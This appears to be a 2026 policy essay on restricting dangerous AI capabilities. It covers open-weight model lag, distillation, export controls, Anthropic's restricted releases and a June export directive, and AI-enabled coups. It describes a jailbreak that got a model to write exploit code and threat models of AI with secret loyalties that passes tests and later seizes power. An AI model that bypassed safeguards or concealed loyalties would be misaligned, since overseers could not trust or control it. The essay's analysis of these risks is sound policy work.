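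Pilz and colleagues imagine a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual, each spending a constant amount. The large developer reaches a dangerous capability first. Later the company can afford it, and eventually the individual can too, but by then the large developer has moved on to something more powerful. In reality, the leaders have also increased their spending faster than anyone else, which widens their lead.

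If a few big spenders usually encounter each new danger first, a government can test and supervise them without watching everybody else. Pilz and colleagues think this addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". The big spenders can also use their stronger models for defence, for instance to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do.

A lead matters less once extra performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues call this point a performance ceiling, and as the leaders approach it, the others catch up. Whether defence is still possible then depends on whether the capability favours attackers. Pilz and colleagues suspect that some biological capabilities do, because even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for an agent designed with a weaker one. Dangerous biological models may also be small. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about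 a thousandth of the computation of GPT-3, which OpenAI developed in the same year. A rule that covers only the largest training runs would miss a dangerous model of that size.

### Why a permanent restriction becomes more intrusive

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between policies that target the frontier and policies that target a fixed level of capability. A government can follow the most advanced systems by continuing to watch the largest computing clusters, however large those become. But to stop novices from engineering smallpox in a garage, it has to restrict the same capability every year, while the cost of reaching it falls.

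Toner writes that an AI task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons similarly needed less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could watch the big enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to suspect anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

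The number of organisations to watch could grow quickly as training costs fall. A rough estimate assumes that ten organisations can spend $100 million on training, and that the number able to afford it doubles each time the price halves. After four years, 810 could afford it if costs fall threefold a year, and nearly 13,000 if they fall sixfold. The real distribution of budgets may be less steep. If the number grows only with the square root of the fall in price, the totals are 90 and 360.

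The regulator must also make fewer mistakes with each organisation. Suppose that every organisation has a 1% chance each year of letting the capability reach an attacker, through carelessness, theft or intent. With ten organisations, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% a year. With 810, it is over 99.9%. To get back to 10%, the regulator would have to reduce each organisation's chance to about one in 8,000. It would have to inspect far more organisations, including small firms and universities, and eventually private individuals, all much more strictly. Even if a permanent restriction on a cheap capability begins with a handful of licences, it therefore eventually needs something like Bostrom's preventive policing.

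This calculation does not count against short restrictions. Under the same assumptions, the number of organisations grows only from ten to between 30 and 60 in the first year, and a government could plausibly supervise that many.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

People don't have to train a model they can download, so the delay before someone publishes the weights of an equivalent model can matter much more than the cost of training.

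*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), measures how far two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, trail closed models. The institute compared their results with those of earlier closed models on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and got as far in the network attack as one from just under seven months earlier. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the gap has narrowed.

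Estimates of the lag in overall ability are similar or somewhat longer. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI (2026) later judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though still behind the leading American models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* puts that gap at about six months, but the closed model it uses for comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, came out only four months before GLM-5.2, according to UK AISI's dates.

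The Beijing company Moonshot AI then released Kimi K3, first as a service on 16 July and later that month as weights for anyone to download. National Law Review reports that it was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It did much less well at attacking computers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed 17 of the 32 network steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to use one to run any program it liked on the target, which is the most serious thing an attacker can do with such a flaw. The most capable models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

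Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and the testers gave the model initial access, so they conclude only that it can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has provided access. They don't estimate how many months it lags behind the best closed models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guesses that it is about six months behind them overall, and at least four.

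The joint test compared the models' capabilities, not how much help a criminal could get from them. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal without vetted access would face Fable's safeguards, which stopped multi-stage attacks at the first prompt in Anthropic's tests. Kimi K3, the weaker open model, may therefore already be more useful to that criminal.

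UK AISI warns that its results do not cover other capabilities, so they cannot be used to estimate the gap in biology. They also do not predict when an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview. The institute describes the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest it has seen, and says its earlier measurements cannot show whether open models will repeat them. If the lag of four to seven months did hold, counting from April 2026, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November.

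Falling training costs alone cannot explain such a short lag. If costs fall threefold a year, a capability that cost $100 million to train still costs about $69 million after four months and $53 million after seven. The developers who follow this quickly are well-funded companies such as Z.ai, whose stock market value CAISI put at $65 billion in July. Attackers get the capability within months because a few such companies pay for the training and then publish the models for free. If those companies stopped publishing, people without large budgets would have to wait years for the cost to fall, unless they could steal or copy a model.

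### Distillation as a leak

American officials suspect that Chinese developers catch up partly by copying. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. Moonshot denied the allegations, and GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that several AI researchers questioned whether they were technically plausible.

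Distillation is hard to stop because whoever is copying a model can do it as a paying customer. It takes millions of interactions with the stronger model, according to GZERO Media, but each can look like ordinary use. To refuse these customers, providers first have to know who they are. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but American export law did not forbid the sales. OpenAI later suspended users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation.

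The Decoder thinks that Kimi K3's cyber results support the accusation. One possible reason is that a copier can learn only from the answers it obtains, and the public version of Claude refuses to write exploits. That would explain how a model could come close to the frontier in ordinary programming but remain far behind in cyberattacks. The results are far from proof, because Moonshot may have trained its model less on security work. If the explanation is right, safeguards on answers keep the most dangerous skills out of copies as well as blocking individual criminals.

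### Adaptation buffers

Toner accepts the nonproliferation argument's premises about catastrophe. She criticises opponents of restriction who show only that it would be draconian and ineffective, because this leaves the danger unsolved. She instead proposes treating the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer", in which society learns what attackers will soon be able to do and prepares for it.

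For cyber, she suggests helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, building the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiling protective equipment, and improving outbreak detection. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field.

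She still supports restriction as a way to lengthen the buffer, by keeping new frontier models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. She also wants better forecasts so that defenders can start earlier.

She considers this less authoritarian than nonproliferation, which requires a government to watch more and more people as the capability spreads. A government that relies on adaptation can use that time to strengthen hospitals, software and laboratories, and then let the restriction lapse. Local governments, start-ups and other organisations can do much of this without anyone's permission, so success doesn't depend on a single enforcement system. Her plan still involves some control, since DNA screening means checking customers who order particular materials, but it leaves other computer users alone.

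Toner acknowledges that defenders may need longer than the buffer lasts. She fears that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, show how this could happen. A user can improve a model without retraining it by letting it compute for longer, or by connecting it to tools and to software that organises its work. In one of their examples, a technique for combining many attempts allowed a small open-weight model to match larger reasoning models. Once someone publishes such a method, everyone who holds the weights can use it, so tests at release may underestimate what a model will later do.

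Defenders also can't use the whole buffer. Pilz and colleagues, who call this window a "critical period", note that a developer without rigorous testing may not realise at once what its model can do. Defenders then have to get access. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it, which would use up half of a four-month buffer. The time left may be enough to fix a browser that updates itself, but probably not to fix rarely patched power and water systems or to develop a vaccine.

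Toner concedes that if several new threats arrive within a few years, adaptation may fail and attackers may cause huge damage. She still prefers adaptation to a long-term clampdown, which she also expects to fail. Her argument is persuasive for cyber, where late repairs still prevent later attacks. It is less persuasive for a pandemic pathogen, because millions of people could die if defences are unfinished, and even a few more months of restriction could be very valuable.

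The two sides disagree less about how long to restrict dangerous models than Toner's title suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution, although Toner reads them as wanting to prevent the spread of these models indefinitely. Both sides want to delay the spread and improve defences. They disagree about how much control is justified to prolong the delay, and what to do if it ends before the defences are ready.

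### What governments can control once weights are public

A government would have to search private computers around the world to find every copy of a published model. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Possible chokepoints are the chips that run a model, the companies that host it and the firms that use it.

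Toner considers chip controls useless for preventing someone from running eight chips in a basement, but a more realistic way to limit how many organisations can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips used to train a frontier model. But GZERO Media reports that years of American export controls pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper models on weaker hardware, and that publishing the weights lets outside developers help these companies.

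Hosting is a more promising point of control for the largest open models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes even at one byte each. That is far more than a gaming computer can hold in memory, so most users will rent machines or pay someone else to run it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large cloud providers could verify their customers, watch for suspicious activity and shut down models that are causing harm. This would restore some of the monitoring that developers lose when they publish a model's weights. However, it would not stop attackers who own enough hardware or rent it in a country without such rules, and it would become less effective as smaller models catch up. It would also give cloud companies control over who can use the largest models.

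Governments can most easily control law-abiding firms. According to GZERO Media, the White House was considering adding Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence. This would disrupt a lot of ordinary business. National Law Review reports that Chinese models handle about 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models. But someone willing to break into a hospital's network is unlikely to obey a ban on downloading an AI model that helps them do it. Just Security similarly argues that American export controls on open models would destroy open access and do little about misuse at home.

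Over 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, opposed a ban on open-weight models in a letter published by Microsoft (2026), arguing that reliance on a few closed providers creates "single points of failure" and weakens competition. Microsoft and Nvidia have a commercial interest in open models, which increase demand for their cloud services and chips. But Anthropic, which sells closed models and would gain from less competition, also opposed blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

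Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models. That depends on what the ban covers. A state can stop its own developers from publishing models and its own companies from using a listed model, but it is unlikely to stop people from keeping copies. A ban on use therefore centralises access for lawful customers without affecting most attackers, whereas a ban on publication can also delay attackers.

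Testing models before publication is a milder measure. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls bans a terrible idea, but argues that open models should not be exempt from requirements to reduce foreseeable risks. Governments can test foreign models even when they have no power over the developer. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They could warn defenders but had no power to make Moonshot delay the release.

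China's government could restrict the flow of open models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that President Xi Jinping endorsed open source and called for "security and controllability" in the same July speech. Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discusses reports that Chinese regulators were talking to companies about limiting the transfer of weights abroad. By October, China had proposed new export controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it can stop the flow of open models, though it is not doing so for now.

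If China and the United States both limited publication, attackers might have to wait years instead of months for an equivalent model. Defenders would gain most of the preparation time Toner wants for them. But two governments would decide which powerful models the rest of the world could have, and neither would have to give up that power once the defences were ready.

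## Kinds of restriction and how much each one centralises

Companies and governments have tried or proposed restrictions that range from filters on single answers to licences for computer chips. How much power each one shifts depends on who decides, whom the decision excludes, whether those people can appeal, and when the restriction ends. The table lists the restrictions roughly from mildest to most severe. The rows on publication thresholds and developer licences describe proposals, and the others draw on measures from 2026.

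| Restriction | Who decides | Who loses access | Appeal | Expiry | What it centralises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | The developer | Anyone whose request looks dangerous | None in practice for a single request | When the developer changes the filter | Access, slightly |
| Identity-checked access | The developer, sometimes with a government | People who can't prove who they are or what they do | A new application to the same company | At the developer's choice | Access |
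| Early release to defenders | The developer | Everyone it has not chosen | Lobbying | On general release | Access, strongly but briefly |
| Safety tests before release | The developer, or government testers if the tests bind | Everyone, until the tests end | Depends on the law | At the end of the test period | Enforcement, if the tests bind |
| Thresholds for publishing weights | Lawmakers, then testers | People who want to run or alter the model themselves | Possible under a statute | Only if the threshold rises | Access and enforcement |
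| Licensing of developers | A licensing agency | Developers without a licence | Possible under a statute | At renewal or repeal | Development and enforcement |
| Export controls by nationality | One government | Foreigners, or everyone if the developer can't check nationality | Negotiation, in the 2026 case | When the government lifts them | Access and enforcement |
| Control of computing power | Governments that control the supply of chips | Companies in the wrong country | A licence application | No fixed date | Development and enforcement |

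### Limits that developers set

Some of a filter's errors are deliberate. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's classifiers also block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model or its filters into giving a blocked answer), because someone who gets slightly past the filter usually reaches only the probably harmless material in the margin. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

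Filters meant to stop attackers can also block defenders. After the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, American closed tools refused to analyse the attacker's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. The defenders instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the code and review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. An appeal would have been too slow to help, but the defenders could switch to another model. One company's filter centralises access only a little as long as rival developers set their filters differently.

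Users can complain about a filter or go elsewhere only if they know it exists. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it told users when it passed their requests to a weaker model because of cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, but not when it did so because it suspected distillation. AI researchers objected, and within two days Anthropic apologised and made those hand-offs visible too. A researcher who doesn't know that a weaker model wrote the answer may also draw false conclusions about what the better model can do.

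Identity checks exclude people according to what they can prove about themselves. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October, and individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers defensive work. Red Team Access, for penetration testing and writing exploits, is open only to organisations, which can give it to at most 75 people. Specialized Access, for tests on systems such as power grids and payments between banks, has a limit of 25 people. A testing firm can qualify for the red-team tier with one recognised credential, such as a recent public credit for discovering a security flaw. Without one, it needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. These are sensible signs of an honest business, but an established firm can produce them more easily than a new one.

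A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic judges the new application too. Approval covers only an organisation's own security work. A firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. The company therefore influences who can sell AI security tools as well as who can use them.

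### Limits that governments set

Government tests before release keep a model from everybody, but only until the tests end. The tests centralise very little if the developer may release the model whatever the testers find. But if the testers can block the release, passing the test works as a licence for that model, and every developer has to satisfy the same agency.

A threshold for publishing weights applies to a single, irreversible decision. Under the international ban that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, the threshold would depend on tested capability, so developers could know in advance whether it applied to them. They could still build a model above the threshold and sell access to it, but people who wanted to run it privately or adapt it would have to rely on the developers' service instead. This dependence would be permanent unless the law included a way to raise the threshold as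 defences improved.

Requiring developers to hold a licence reduces competition more than any vetting programme does, because a company without a licence can't build the model at all. But those refused a licence may have better legal protection than those who fail vetting. A licensing statute can require the agency to publish its criteria, give reasons for its decisions and defend a refusal in court, while a company that vets its own customers usually has no such duties.

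Controlling computing power can stop developers before they have built anything. In November, the US Commerce Department closed a gap in its export controls on advanced chips. Companies in China could not buy the chips freely, but they could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim is to stop companies from using rented access to get around the limits on physical shipments.

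The rule requires a licence when a supplier knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that serves certain foreign companies on a large scale. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. A large scale means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

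A data centre can't easily avoid the rule by withholding information about its customers, because the law then presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The rule can also cover chips that a foreign data centre installed earlier if the centre takes on new customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Officials consider licence applications case by case, and they can also require a licence just by telling a company that a particular shipment is too risky.

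These details mean the rule does little to stop individual attackers. Frontier training runs use hundreds of thousands of chips, so a limit of 750 seriously hampers a Chinese company that wants to train a leading model. Running an existing model takes far fewer chips. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 35 of them can hold Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter, and 750 can hold about 20 copies. A criminal group would need only a small part of the permitted amount, and the limit doesn't apply to a group in a country outside the list.

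The rule centralises development because it handicaps one set of developers. It centralises enforcement too, because data centres around the world must now check who owns their customers to satisfy one American agency. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials suspect that buyers pass chips on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting. A Brazilian cloud company therefore needs a licence that an American competitor operating in Brazil does not.

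### From Project Glasswing to the export controls

One case between April and July 2026 involved both the milder restrictions and the harsher ones. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to the partners in Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The list price was $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output (a token is a short piece of text). By November, a newer version, Mythos 5.2, cost about two-thirds less, at $8 and $40, but customers still needed Anthropic's approval.

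Outside Anthropic, the developer Simon Willison supported the April restriction in a blog post, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). He relayed Anthropic's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare, and added that AI was progressing quickly.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including operators of power, water and health systems. By then, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each new partner had to meet the company's security requirements, and that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and thought hundreds of thousands of organisations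 and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 needed access, the roughly 200 partners would have been 0.1% of them. Selecting partners this way made sense for protecting the most important software first, but it left almost every defender without access.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on the same day. It gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

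This review is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, rightly notes that the order still builds substantial government machinery. A later administration could make the review compulsory without creating the tests or the agencies' expertise from scratch. Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't check whether the NSA has set the right threshold.

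On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its vetted partners. Axios reported that requests blocked on Fable went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which lacked the reasoning ability to carry them out. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unblocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

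On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to The Next Web, this was the first export control on particular AI models rather than chips.

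Accounts of the government's reasons differ. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the Commerce Secretary's letter cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. These accounts can both be true if the letter named a general danger without giving evidence for it.

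The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found prompts that made Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix whatever was wrong with it. When Anthropic repeated the test on other models, several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the demonstration code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

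If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no extra help. The results come from the company that wanted its product restored, but about 100 cybersecurity leaders, including former security chiefs of large technology firms, asked the government to reverse the order. They argued that it had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the ban as a reason not to rely on American AI, and its shares rose 33%.

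The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable returned on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

Some effects outlasted the order. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. The company promised to give officials early access to major new models and their safeguards, tell them promptly about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government research. It says these promises partly continue earlier cooperation, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department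 dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Early access was voluntary under the executive order, but Anthropic promised it while the government was keeping the company's best product off the market.

Restricted access then became routine. In September, OpenAI divided access to its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, much as it had with earlier models. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported at the time that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers the model's full abilities. By November, Anthropic had separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists, as described in *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

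### The charge that restriction concentrates power

The Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank, published *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* on 29 June 2026, the day before the controls ended. The paper argues that export controls, limited releases and heavy safeguards let a few companies and agencies control who benefits from AI, and leave users with less choice and information. It recommends working on resilience instead, above all by repairing software faster.

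The charge that restrictions centralise power is largely correct. In April, Anthropic alone chose who could use Mythos. By the end of June, it was coordinating further access with the government, and for 18 days the Commerce Department had the final say over Fable, a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Access decisions and enforcement therefore moved to fewer bodies. Development did not become more centralised, because Anthropic's competitors could still build and sell their models. This limited the damage, since customers who lost Fable could switch to GPT-5.5 or, from the next day, to GLM-5.2.

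The clearinghouse in the executive order deals with flaws in ordinary software. The review of AI models is a separate scheme that developers may decline. The Stimson Center overstates the government's formal powers when it describes the order as mandating a clearinghouse to coordinate federal screening of AI models.

Its most serious charge is that officials can use safety measures to discipline companies they dislike. The government's turn towards stricter control followed a public clash over the military use of Claude. Only Anthropic received an order in June, although by its account a competitor's model could do the same things. The clash and its timing are grounds for suspicion, but they don't prove a political motive. Officials may simply have been too cautious, since Fable was new and unusually capable, Amazon had just reported a way around its safeguards, and they had no agreed standard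 for judging how serious a jailbreak was. When an order gives no specific reasons, nobody outside the government can tell whether it was caution or punishment, and other companies may avoid quarrels with officials just in case.

The claim that restriction takes resources from defence is weaker. The Stimson Center notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. This would hurt defence, but nothing suggests that the money saved would pay for access restrictions. Glasswing combined restricted access with money and tools for defenders. Restriction competes with resilience for political attention, but a government can afford both.

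Supporters reply that a temporary limit on the first model of its kind was proportionate. How strong this reply is depends on the restriction. Glasswing had a clear purpose, lasted nine weeks before the public got a safeguarded version, and grew from about 50 partners to about 200 in that time, and nobody lost a product they already used. The Stimson Center concedes that temporary restriction "may have been the right choice" for Mythos, but still worries that less scrupulous companies could cite the precedent to control who uses AI and what answers they get.

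The June order is much harder to defend in this way. If its purpose was to keep foreign intelligence services from using a jailbreak, it was very broad, since it also disabled the model for American hospitals and security teams. Anthropic could have addressed the problem more narrowly by improving the classifier while Fable stayed available, or by sending more requests to the older model in the meantime. The order also meets all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria for an extraordinary measure, because it responded to a harm that nobody had demonstrated, restricted people who had done nothing wrong, and bypassed the ordinary rulemaking process. The suspected ability was already available from other companies, which weakens supporters' arguments that officials with incomplete information should err on the side of safety and that 18 days is a short time.

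Other restrictions could work differently from this one badly explained order. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. It has begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It would probably score high on the others, since it took little more than a request to fix some code. A rule would need a way to combine the scores. The most reasonable approach gives priority to the added ability, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is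 harmless however easy it is to find and use.

The Commerce Department has shown that it can regulate through published rules. Its November rule on chips sets a numerical threshold, gives data centres that already serve the affected companies 90 days to obtain a licence, and invites public comment. Officials keep considerable discretion, but a company can read the rule and plan for it, which Anthropic could not do on 12 June. Yet the chip rule restricts who can develop AI far more than the June order did. Clear rules make power less arbitrary but don't necessarily spread it more widely, so critics who object to both arbitrary and concentrated power need a separate remedy for each.

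Clear rules also fail to protect developers if officials can bypass them. The executive order of 2 June disclaimed any mandatory licence for AI models, but the disclaimer covered only powers created by the same section. Ten days later, the government used its older export control powers to impose a licence requirement on two models by letter. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would restrain this only if it also limited those older powers. Otherwise, developers would have to satisfy the new process and could still face a licence requirement imposed by letter.

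## Wide distribution of AI as a check on power

Customers who lost Fable in June could switch to another model, and they got it back after 18 days. The critics' larger fear is that a few people will one day control AI far better than anyone else's, with no substitute available. To prevent this, the critics would give as many people as possible access to capable AI. Wide distribution is a much better answer to some abuses of such control than to others.

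### How a few people could abuse exclusive control

Anyone who wants to seize power has so far needed soldiers to obey, officials to keep working, and enough of the public to go along. In August 1991, a coup attempt by Soviet hardliners in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite units would not storm the Russian parliament.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in 2025 by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for this help, allowing a very small group, or even one person, to seize power, including in an established democracy. They mean systems that are more broadly capable than humans and could outdo experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and attacking computers.

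The most direct route to centralising power is for a head of state or military commander to replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. An officer who receives an illegal order can refuse it, and a clerk who sees one can tell a journalist. A system built to obey the leader would do neither. The replacements need not look like a plot at the time, because each one can also save money or keep soldiers out of danger.

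Secret loyalties are harder to notice. The people who build an AI system could train it to serve them while it appears to serve its official owner. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. If developers use AI systems to build the next generation, a hidden loyalty could pass from one model to its successors without anyone inserting it again.

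The third danger is exclusive access, in which a few insiders use far better models than anyone else. A company's leaders could ask such a model for a strategy against a regulator or a rival while everyone else, including the regulator, has only weaker models. Some restrictions widen this gap. If a company judges a model too dangerous to release but lets its own staff use it, the delay protects the public from outside attackers but also increases the insiders' lead. A six-month lead would matter more if AI were speeding up AI research, because the insiders would get further ahead in that time.

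Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies set and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

Publishing model weights would only partly check power. It helps most against exclusive access, since a regulator or newspaper could at least run a capable model of its own. It does little against a general who has sole control of military drones, because a citizen running a good model on a rented server can't take that control away. It helps somewhat against secret loyalties, since outsiders can examine published weights, but a well-hidden loyalty is hard to find and the army may be running a different version. A company can also share its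 best model with a parliament, the courts and outside auditors without publishing it, which limits the insiders' advantage without giving criminals access.

This argument rests on possible mechanisms, since nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup and today's systems can't replace an army. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can put a sound probability on AI catastrophes, and their objection applies to AI-enabled coups as much as to AI-enabled pandemics. Critics of restriction therefore can't treat the risk of coups as established and the risk of pandemics as speculation.

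### Dependence between states

A foreign government that relies on an American model is in a similar position to a citizen who relies on a company. The June order cut off customers around the world, and their governments had no part in the decision. Daily Sabah's *Who controls intelligence?* (2026), a Turkish commentary, concludes that access another country can end overnight "cannot be the sole foundation" for public services, defence, health care or finance.

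Others quickly drew the same conclusion. Lawfare reports that within two days of Z.ai launching GLM-5.2, Rio de Janeiro's city government had published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), the analyst Saif Khan predicted that, at least on the margin, much of the world would come to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models.

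Few countries can avoid dependence by building everything themselves. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. According to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, written by one of the index's compilers, it covers 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, including 50 language models. Developers have disclosed how 40 of these were made: 17 from scratch, 19 by adapting an existing open-weight model, and 4 by both methods. CNAS (2026) found that three-fifths of the foreign models these projects build on are American, with Meta's Llama the most common.

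Use of Chinese models is growing. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it was released in March, received money from the Japanese government's AI programme and turned out to be an adaptation of DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model is built on Qwen. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives both examples and warns that an institution able to spread a resource "can also meter it".

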